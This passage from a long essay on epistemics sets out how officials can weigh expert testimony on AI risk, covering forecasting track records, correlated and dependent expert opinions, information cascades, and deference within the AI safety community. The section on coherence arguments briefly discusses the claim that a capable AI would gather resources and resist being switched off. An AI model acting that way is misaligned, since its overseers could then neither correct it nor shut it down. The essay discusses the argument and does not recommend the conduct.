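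Todd reports that events have so far moved 70–90% as fast as that scenario, *AI 2027*, described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

When Collier asked how much the 2021 story should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that the later scenario covers fewer years but more technological changes, including an explosion of AI research done by AI. He also said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

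Kokotajlo's record seems a good reason to take his estimate seriously when he tells senators that there is a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. It is a weaker reason to believe him about what such systems would do afterwards, since little in his 2021 story tested that. His forecasts about society were his least accurate, so there is also reason for more caution about his predictions of how governments and companies will behave.

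### LeCun and the sceptics

LeCun's best-known claim, that today's language models will not reach human-level intelligence, is much harder to score because it has no date and no agreed test. AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026, but LeCun could answer that mathematics is only one part of human intelligence. He could also say that companies now train their models by trial and error on tasks, as well as on text, so these are no longer the systems he had in mind. Both answers are reasonable, but they leave no obvious way to show that his claim is wrong, so for now he deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

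A committee could ask LeCun to name something that no system built on a language model will be able to do by the end of 2028, and to say how sure he is. It could ask Yudkowsky to name an event that he thinks is likely by the end of 2028 and most AI researchers do not.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made a clearer error. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming progress in mathematics. Todd notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but it came true in little more than a year.

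### Who has been right about the pace of AI

Marcus was not alone in underestimating AI progress. Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts by several groups with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

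The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

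Todd is grading his own forecasts as well as other people's, but he is open about his failures, which are large. A greater weakness is that most of these questions depend on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so everyone who expected fast progress looks wise on nearly every question. If progress slowed sharply in 2027, the same people could quickly look foolish. Bold forecasters were not right about everything. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

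Company leaders have predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than most disinterested forecasters. This weakens one common reason for dismissing them, which is their financial interest in making AI sound powerful. But it is little evidence of whether they can control what they are building.

### Did the better forecasters expect more danger, or less?

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics to forecast events over the next few years and threats to humanity over the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

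Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to results that AI actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

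The experts' real advantage is far smaller than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them assumes the questions were independent, but the same fast trend lay behind all four results.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across the questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

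Both groups easily outperformed educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the present trend would continue, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Policymakers should compare a prominent person's record with the same two assumptions, since a forecaster who has only predicted more of the same may have shown no special insight.

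The Forecasting Research Institute found little relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction and other long-term risks. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known, then compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

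Forecasting skill may still be useful for judging long-term risk. Participants differed little in accuracy, and only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so the tournament could easily have missed a modest connection. The settled questions also tested different knowledge. Someone can predict benchmark scores or the price of hydrogen well without knowing whether people could control a superintelligence. But an official can't assume that forecasters with good short-term records are less worried, or that those who foresaw rapid progress must be right about extinction. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, long after the one year that Hinton gave Congress will have ended.

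## How many independent opinions stand behind a view

Most legislators wouldn't act on one person's word, however good that person's record, so they look for others who agree. Goldman warns that such agreement can add no evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard the guru's claim learns nothing more about whether it is true by hearing the followers repeat it. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

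### When a second opinion adds something

Goldman proves this with the likelihood ratio. Let H be the claim that the danger is real, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing H. P(X | H) means the probability that X believes H if H is true. A novice who learns that both experts believe H should multiply the odds of H by

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H).

The probability that both believe it is the probability that X does, times the probability that Y does given that X does. So the ratio splits into two factors:

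P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H).

The left-hand factor is what the novice learns from X alone, and the right-hand factor is what Y adds. A blind follower agrees with X with probability 1 whether H is true or false, so Y's factor is 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. Someone who adopts X's opinion only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

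Take the cautious expert whose alarm raised a legislator's credence from 5% to 9.5%, which is odds of 2 to 19. What a second alarmed expert adds depends on how that expert came to be alarmed:

- An independent expert of the same quality would sound the alarm with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not, whatever the other expert thought. The odds double again to 4 to 19, or 17.4%.
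- A mere follower leaves the credence at 9.5%.
- A partly independent colleague might agree with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.75 if it were not. That factor is 1.2, so the odds become 2.4 to 19, or 11.2%.

Independence here means conditional independence, in which two opinions are linked only through the truth of the matter. Independent experts can still agree often. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't prove copying. To judge whether two experts are independent, we need to find out whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

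Goldman describes two ways Y might catch a mistake of X's. Y might reach the belief by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections X never considered, and find that they fail.

A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose three independent experts of the cautious kind are alarmed, while a fourth is calm and has 20 followers who are calm too. The calm outnumber the alarmed 21 to 3. But the three alarmed experts together multiply the odds of danger by 8, the calm expert multiplies them by one-third, and the followers add no evidence, so the odds rise by a factor of 8/3 and the legislator's credence goes from 5% to about 12%. Goldman's own example is that creationists would not become more believable than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. Independence isn't sufficient either, since a thousand independent people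 who know nothing about AI each have a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

### Coady's and Lackey's objections

The philosopher David Coady argued in 2006 that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. Alves and Posselt reconstruct his argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Suppose many sensible people trust a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre because they know her record. They believe whatever she predicts for tomorrow, so on Goldman's account they are only reflecting her. But they may be good judges of forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting, and a novice who sees how many of them rely on her has more reason to expect the cold day she predicts. Coady thinks Goldman went wrong by treating the probabilities as fixed. They measure how confident the novice can rationally be given the evidence, and learning who trusts an expert can change them.

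In an invented example, a legislator thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a careful researcher or a crank. A careful researcher would warn of a danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.3 if it were not, while a crank would warn half the time whether or not it were real. The speaker's warning raises the legislator's credence that the danger is real from 5% to 8.4%. Then an engineer who has worked with the speaker, but has never studied AI risk, adopts the speaker's view. The engineer would do so with probability 0.9 if the speaker were careful and 0.3 if the speaker were a crank, so the legislator's credence rises to 10.7%.

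The engineer has provided evidence that the speaker is careful, and a careful speaker's warning deserves more weight. But even if a thousand endorsements made the legislator certain that the speaker was careful, the credence would not rise above 13.6%. Only someone with separate evidence about AI could raise it further.

Goldman's formula gives the right answer here if it includes the legislator's doubts about the speaker. A true warning is more likely than a false one to come from a careful researcher, so the legislator should put the probability that the engineer agrees at 0.69 if the danger is real and 0.53 if it is not. Coady has refuted the rule of thumb that followers never add evidence, but Goldman's formula still works without it.

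Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection is that depending on someone else never cancels a person's opinion by itself, because it matters how the person depends on them. Barnett explains this with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three equally able classmates' papers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the opposite one, and Chad copied his from Beth. Lackey thinks Chad's answer still counts for something if he relied on Beth "autonomously", for example by checking her working or considering whether she is good at logic. If he copied blindly, she thinks his answer counts for nothing, but only because he was irrational, and a person who would have copied any nonsense isn't the equal of Anna and Beth.

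Barnett replies with a hypothetical in which millions of people judge a chick's sex by how it struts. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. A bystander should be 90% confident that a chick is male whether one of these people says so or all of them do. None of them is irrational, so the extra opinions must be worthless because they are dependent, even though nobody copied anybody and they may all have discovered the method separately.

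He proposes a test that covers both kinds of case. If you could have been certain, before hearing the second opinion, that it would match the first, the two count as one. Suppose Beth is right five times in six and Chad spots half of her mistakes. Chad's agreement was not certain, and it raises the probability that her answer is right from 83% to 91%. Agreement from an equally able student working alone would have raised it to 96%. If Chad checks her work but never changes anything, his agreement leaves the probability at 83%.

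The test also guards against counting the same support twice. If the student already knew that Chad had checked Beth's abilities and approved of them, Chad's copying Beth adds no further evidence. Likewise, a senator who trusts Hinton more because a respected colleague vouches for him shouldn't give Hinton's warning still more weight when that colleague repeats it.

Goldman's claim still holds in this form. Another opinion supports a view only to the extent that, given everything the listener already knows, the opinion was more likely to appear if the view is true than if it is false. The opinions of Lackey's thoughtful follower and Coady's good judge of forecasters can meet this condition, while those of a large number of people using one method can fail to meet it.

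### Counting correlated experts

Most experts are neither pure followers nor wholly independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what a group of such people is worth. They describe the limits as "remarkably low". Their simplest case has n equally accurate experts, with the same correlation r between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and if r is 1 they all make the same error. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler calculated how uncertain a decision-maker would remain after consulting the correlated experts, then found how many independent ones would leave the same uncertainty. The answer is

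n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of n correlated estimates has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) sets out for people who rate AI systems' answers. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

Suppose 20 experts estimate when AI will be able to do all of a top researcher's work, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average from 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent experts. Adding more experts with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1/0.5, or 2, because averaging cancels the errors experts make separately but not the ones they share.

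| Correlation between errors | 5 experts are worth | 20 experts are worth | 1,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The same limit of 1/r appears in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), where the experts give probabilities instead of dates or quantities. This limit can greatly change a credence. If 20 independent experts each doubled the odds of danger, a legislator who started at 5% would end above 99.99%. If the 20 count as only 1.9 independent experts, the legislator should end at about 16%.

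A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. INSEAD Knowledge cites research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. Nobody can measure the correlation for predictions of human extinction, because that requires knowing how wrong each expert was. But almost every kind of forecaster underestimated recent AI progress, so their errors about its pace are probably well correlated. An official can try several values of r and see whether the decision changes.

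Consulting more colleagues from the same group helps little. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that an additional correlated expert usually brings very little new information. In the example of 20 experts correlated at 0.5, adding 20 more such experts would raise the group's worth by only about 0.05 of an independent expert, while adding one equally good outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it by 1.

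### The employees who backed Coxon

The statements from Anthropic in September 2026 came from three people, Coxon, Hubinger and Marks. How many independent opinions the statements represent depends on the claim.

Hubinger and Marks added a lot of evidence on whether people at Anthropic sincerely fear extinction. Each knew his own views without relying on Coxon, and either could have contradicted him. In an interview carried by TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said one could have imagined others at the company distancing themselves from Coxon, but a top scientist there endorsed what he had written. By Barnett's test, their agreement is valuable because nobody could take it for granted.

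Their agreement adds less evidence about whether AI will kill people. All three worked for the same company. Ramkumar's interviewer noted that it built its reputation on AI safety, and people who fear AI are more likely to apply there. The three could also see much of the same internal evidence and hear the same arguments from one another. Someone who knew only that Hubinger led alignment research at Anthropic could have guessed that he took the danger seriously. His saying so in public surprised people, but it is evidence of his candour and the company's culture more than of the danger.

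The three do differ, however. Coxon worked on pretraining, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he resigned over the prospect of AI that improves itself. Marks leads work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than they are. So Coxon may have had better evidence about how fast models improve, and Marks about whether people can check what the models do. If the errors of all three were correlated at 0.5, their views would count as 1.5 independent opinions, and at 0.8 as about 1.2. Adding 50 more colleagues would still keep the total below 2 at a correlation of 0.5.

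The best-known of the three may also have been the least independent. Mills reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and part of Coxon's message was that he had heard colleagues express fear in private. Barnett compares this sort of situation to a photocopy, which adds nothing once you have the original. If you have only a poor copy, the original is still worth seeing. A senator who had read Coxon's posts would have had good reason to question Hubinger and Marks, who work on controlling AI, but after questioning them would have had less to learn from Coxon about that subject.

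Marks also wrote that concern at AI developers generally increases with seniority, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senior people may be more worried because they see more evidence, or because they have spent longer among worried colleagues. Worried people may also be more likely to stay and be promoted. The pattern is evidence of danger only if the first explanation is right. It would be more convincing if it also appeared at a company with a culture more relaxed about AI risk.

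Axios argues that ignoring these insiders would be reckless because they see models before the public does, but concedes that outsiders cannot validate such vague warnings. Both points seem right. Because the insiders share access to the same unreleased models, they count as one source, but a well-placed source can matter a great deal. Axios also mentions that OpenAI leaders, including Altman, had warned days earlier that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. They work with different models at a rival firm, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from a fourth person at Anthropic. It isn't wholly independent, though, since the two companies follow each other's research and Coxon had reportedly worked at both.

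### Reading an open letter

An open letter makes the problem worse, because its most prominent feature is usually the number of signatures. If the signatories' errors are correlated at 0.3, both 1,000 and 10,000 signatures are equivalent to about 3.3 independent opinions.

The spread of signatures across institutions is more informative than the total. Suppose 1,000 people sign a letter, 100 from each of ten institutions, with errors correlated at 0.5 within an institution and not at all between institutions. Each institution then counts as about 2 independent opinions, and the whole letter as about 20. A second letter has only 40 signatories, but they come from 40 institutions and reached their views separately, so it counts as 40 opinions, twice as many as the first. Both figures are too high because researchers everywhere read many of the same papers, but the smaller letter could easily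 still be stronger evidence.

People's reasons for signing also matter, since someone may sign because a supervisor did or because Hinton's name was at the top. By Coady's argument, such a signature may still be slight evidence that Hinton is trustworthy, but a legislator who already knows his standing in the field learns almost nothing from it. Organisers can help by collecting signatures before they reveal who else has signed, and by publishing how many people they asked.

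Even when signatures are independent, the wording limits what they can show, because a sentence that many people will sign has to suit people with very different beliefs. Someone who put the risk of extinction at only 1% could sign the 2023 statement, so a legislator could not tell from any number of signatures whether the risk was nearer 1% or 50%.

To learn more from a letter, an official could call ten signatories chosen at random and ask each what evidence persuaded them and when. If all ten mention the same essay, their signatures should count as little more than one independent opinion. The signatures deserve more weight if the signatories mention their own experiments or say they were worried before they had heard of the letter.

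### Signs of independence

The best sign that two opinions are independent is that they rest on different evidence. An outside evaluator who tests a model and a company researcher who has watched its training can each notice something the other missed. Investigators from METR examined OpenAI's agents, while researchers found traces of agents on other websites. Because the two groups looked at different material, their findings support each other more than two commentaries on the same incident would.

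Different methods also matter, because people can share a method without sharing anything else. If five forecasters all extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, their dates will be similar, and all five will be wrong if the trend changes. They can still catch one another's arithmetic errors, since real people, unlike Barnett's chicken-sexers, do misapply methods. A sixth forecaster who instead estimates how much computing power companies can afford helps check whether the trend will continue.

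It also matters whether experts accept each other's reasons. Suppose a third of a panel expects disaster because they think AI will improve suddenly, a third because they think it will improve too gradually for anyone to react, and a third expects no disaster. Two-thirds of the panel predict disaster, but two-thirds also reject each argument for it. The majority's prediction would be more convincing if its members thought both arguments had some force.

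Barnett also describes Dawn, who asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She doesn't consistently follow any one of them, so nobody would see the copying from the conclusions alone. She may be more accurate than any of her friends, but someone who has already heard all three learns nothing from her. Many committee and think tank reports combine expert opinions in a similar way. They can be an excellent substitute for hearing the experts, but an official who has already heard the experts shouldn't count the report as another independent opinion.

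Finally, an official can check whether two people have disagreed before. Hinton and LeCun have taken opposite sides on extinction risk for years, so if both told Congress that a particular system was too dangerous to release, that would be much stronger evidence than the same warning from Hinton and Bengio, who usually agree. But two people can disagree without the second opinion adding any information. Barnett imagines Chad rolling a die before each question. If he rolls a six, he gives the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies her. They disagree one time in six, but his answers add nothing to hers. A contrarian who always contradicts her adds nothing either. A record of disagreement is a good sign when the person had reasons for dissenting and was sometimes right.

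## How agreement has formed in the AI safety community

Many of the people who warn about AI have known one another for years. They argue on the same two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and many have worked for or taken grants from the same few organisations. They may agree because each has judged the evidence, or because each adopted the view from people who already held it. When one person after another does the latter, the result is a deference cascade, in which agreement can grow a great deal without anyone finding new evidence.

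### Deciding in turn

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who take turns choosing between two answers. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Suppose the two answers are equally likely at the start, and each person's evidence points to the right one 70% of the time. Ann goes first and follows her evidence, so Bob can work out what it was from her choice. If his own evidence agrees, he chooses the same answer. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out, and in this version an undecided person follows their own evidence.

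When Ann and Bob agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. If Carol, who comes third, has evidence that points the other way, it only cuts the odds to about 2.3 to 1, so she copies them whatever her evidence is. Dan knows he can learn nothing from Carol's choice, so he is in the same position and copies them too, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob disagree, their evidence cancels out and Carol relies only on her own.

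The first two people are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If one is right and the other wrong, the process starts again, so the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%, however large it is. If 100 people had instead published their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

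The result depends on what undecided people do. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin, so Bob sometimes joins Ann by chance, and the group is wrong about 25% of the time, barely better than the 30% error rate of one person alone. *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) describes a similar case in which private evidence is right two-thirds of the time, and the group still has a one in five chance of being wrong after 100 decisions.

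Reputation can make this worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), discusses "fashion leaders", whom others believe to have better evidence. If Ann's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob will follow her even when his own evidence conflicts, and so will everyone else. The group is then wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as before, although one member is now slightly better informed. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this by voting in reverse order of seniority. A committee with a panel on AI could likewise hear the least famous witness first, or collect written answers before anyone speaks.

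A cascade is also easy to break, because everyone in it knows how little evidence it rests on. One new piece of public evidence, no better than Ann's, can be enough to make people start acting on their own evidence again. Stubborn people who overrate their own evidence also help, because they act on it when others would conform, which reveals it to everyone who comes later.

Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades don't normally form when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because small differences in their evidence then affect what they do. AI researchers who publish probabilities and long arguments reveal much more than Ann does. A full cascade is more likely over yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign a letter, take a job in AI safety or fund a project.

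### When one person has half the influence

Researchers also talk to one another repeatedly and adjust their views. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, modelled a group whose members start with independent, imperfect estimates of some quantity. Each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to. In a well-connected group, everyone converges on the same weighted average of the starting estimates. A person's influence is their weight in that average, and it is greater when influential people listen to them.

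As a group grows, its final estimate approaches the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps a large share of the influence, that person's error never averages out.

Suppose 99 researchers each give half their attention to a leader and half to their own opinion. The leader gives half to their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99. The leader ends up with half the influence. If all the starting estimates are equally accurate, with variance σ², the variance of the final figure is σ² multiplied by the sum of the squared influences:

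0.5² + 99 × (0.5/99)² ≈ 0.2525.

These 100 people's collective estimate has almost the same variance as the average of four independent estimates, so they are worth about four independent opinions. Ten thousand people with the same kind of leader would also be worth about four. If the leader listened less to others and gave 90% of their attention to their own opinion, the 100 would be worth only about 1.4.

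Giving the leader half the influence would be right only if the leader's estimate were as reliable as the average of the other 99. That is hard to believe about forecasts of AI, even if the leader knows more than the others.

A small group that everyone listens to does the same damage as a single leader. Jackson and Golub also found that how quickly a group reaches agreement need not be related to whether it is right. But *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* reports two experimental studies in which influence made a group's beliefs more accurate under the right conditions. Influence is harmful when it is concentrated in a few people, so it is worth finding out how concentrated it has been in AI safety.

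### Whom people said they deferred to

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), published in October 2022, the researcher Sam Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent judgements, when all of them came from perhaps ten people. He then asked users of the two forums to name the three people they deferred to most, in order.

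*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports a survey of 91 people about whose views on AI timelines they defer to. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the general picture.

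These five people represent fewer than five independent views. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Yudkowsky in a group with his institute and gave Kokotajlo a group of his own. Respondents therefore relied mostly on three sources besides their own judgement.

The survey is weak evidence about the whole community. Anyone who saw it could answer, and nobody had to say how much weight they gave each person. The line between deferring and judging for oneself is also vague. Someone who read Cotra's work for an afternoon and found it convincing could reasonably have named either Cotra or themselves. One commenter thought people might claim their own view because it is embarrassing not to have one. Another suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to those named more often.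 If either is right, influence was even more concentrated than the answers suggest.

A commenter on Clarke's original post had tried to trace such a chain in 2018. More than a dozen people had said that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. Some of those smart people had heard it from others, and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions were little more evidence than a single opinion, though the prediction came true about a year later.

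In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees and published 59 sets of answers in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026). The leaders agreed much more about when powerful AI would arrive than about how it would turn out. The median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do over 90% of jobs better and more cheaply than people was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Estimates of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The survey didn't ask whom the leaders deferred to.

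Forty-three of the 59 also wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members making this argument, and then polled them. The critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser conceded the effect was real but thought it small, since attendees had voted the memos up and many had probably answered before reading them. The organiser didn't have the full data. Comparing people's answers before and after they read the memos would do much to settle the question.

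### The forecast from biology

Cotra owed much of her influence to a long draft report she circulated in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. In it, she tried to estimate when AI would arrive that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person in their early thirties has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. That was her lowest estimate of the computation needed to train such an AI. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was her estimate of all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Her other estimates fell in between.

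She gave each comparison a weight. She then forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, and calculated when a developer could afford the training. Her median estimate was about 2050.

The highest estimate is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the date depended heavily on the weights, which were largely a matter of judgement. Readers could check the arithmetic, but most had to accept Cotra's weights or choose their own. Clarke's examples of how to report a timeline include one person who put their own numbers into Cotra's framework after 30 minutes' thought and got 2030, and another who deferred to her because she seemed to have thought about it most. Karnofsky brought her method to a wider audience in a series of essays in 2021.

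In August 2022, two months before Clarke's survey, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. Anyone who had adopted 2050 from her and missed the change was now deferring to a forecast she no longer held.

Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in 2021, arguing that machines use computation so differently from brains or evolution that comparing them tells us very little. In December 2025 he made a broader accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) and invited people to refute it. He says that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, especially in Oxford, had bad AI timelines, that these timelines controlled funding, and that their supporters promoted them at the expense of saner views.

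One reply to Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by people close to Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that publicity would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog’s quick takes* that the organisation had no single view.

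So the funder's staff and advisers probably disagreed more than outsiders could see. But this supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint. If people who expected AI soon kept quiet about it, everyone else saw more agreement on later dates than existed, much as Carol sees Ann's and Bob's choices but not their evidence.

Forecasters seem to have moved away from Cotra's method mainly because better evidence became available. By 2025 METR was measuring the length of software tasks that AI could complete, and forecasters could extend that trend without guessing how much computation evolution had used. People who worked through Cotra's 2020 report had been persuaded by its reasoning, but those who merely quoted its date had been persuaded by Cotra's standing and had no way to notice when the reasoning went out of date.

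### The argument from coherence

Another influential argument started from mathematics. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, a trader could charge them a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until their money ran out. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, which means scoring every outcome and choosing the action with the highest average score.

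Yudkowsky and others applied results like this to AI. They argued that a very capable system would avoid preferences that others could exploit, so it would act as if it were pursuing one consistent goal. Almost any such goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. Readers who couldn't judge claims about neural networks might well have trusted this argument because it drew on a theorem.

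Some of the best criticism came from people who shared the worry. In 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score whole histories of the world. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a function that scores twitching highest. So the theorems alone don't rule out a harmless system. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley focused on one of the theorems' conditions, completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. He argued that an agent without complete preferences can still avoid exploitation by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent could often do better by settling its open preferences in advance, which would bring it closer to having a single goal.

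The community corrected the argument partly because supporters had written it down in enough detail for others to find the gaps. But the correction was slow. The economist Robert Aumann had worked out a theory of utility without completeness in 1962, so anyone who consulted the older literature could have raised Thornley's objection decades earlier. The prestige of mathematics, and of the people using it, probably discouraged some readers from checking.

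The argument from the theorems now has a much smaller role. Kokotajlo didn't need it when he warned the Senate about misaligned AI, since he could point to the behaviour of real systems. But anyone who had believed in the danger because of the theorems should have become at least a little less worried when the argument weakened, until they saw the newer evidence. If their estimate of the danger never changed, the theorems were probably not their real reason. An official could ask a witness which of their old arguments have failed, and how much their estimate changed each time.

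### Founder effects

The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) recalls in *The problem of graceful deference* that when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave an elaborate explanation about the design of possible minds. He now wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and that he knew some mathematics.

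He thinks Yudkowsky had several "founder effects" on the field. Biologists use the term for the lasting influence of the few individuals who start a new population. One result, in his view, was that many people in the field followed Yudkowsky into the same mistake, putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI.

*Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, offers a reason to expect this. It extends the network model to groups in which most people start with no opinion. A person's influence is then roughly proportional to the number of people who first hear about the subject through them. Yudkowsky introduced many people to AI risk. A commenter on Clarke's post read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and thought the argument made sense. But the commenter "was mostly deferring" to Yudkowsky, whom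 they considered much smarter on these matters.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued with Yudkowsky for many years, disputed Benson-Tilsen's account. He thought Yudkowsky had made mistakes that were obvious at the time, such as believing that a small team could win the race to build AI while making it safe. Dai argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied such questions for themselves, and that Yudkowsky had encouraged too much deference by writing so confidently. Benson-Tilsen answered that newcomers can't become experts on everything at once. He still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but thinks that deferring to him did harm.

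Outside critics Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) go further, saying in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer, only a central figure, Yudkowsky. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and that their critics say will destroy the world, so they have an interest in portraying the other side as one man's followers. Yudkowsky is influential, but Clarke's respondents named Cotra far more often on timelines, and the community has not simply copied his near-certainty, since its estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 5% to 95%.

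### The forecasts everyone compares themselves with

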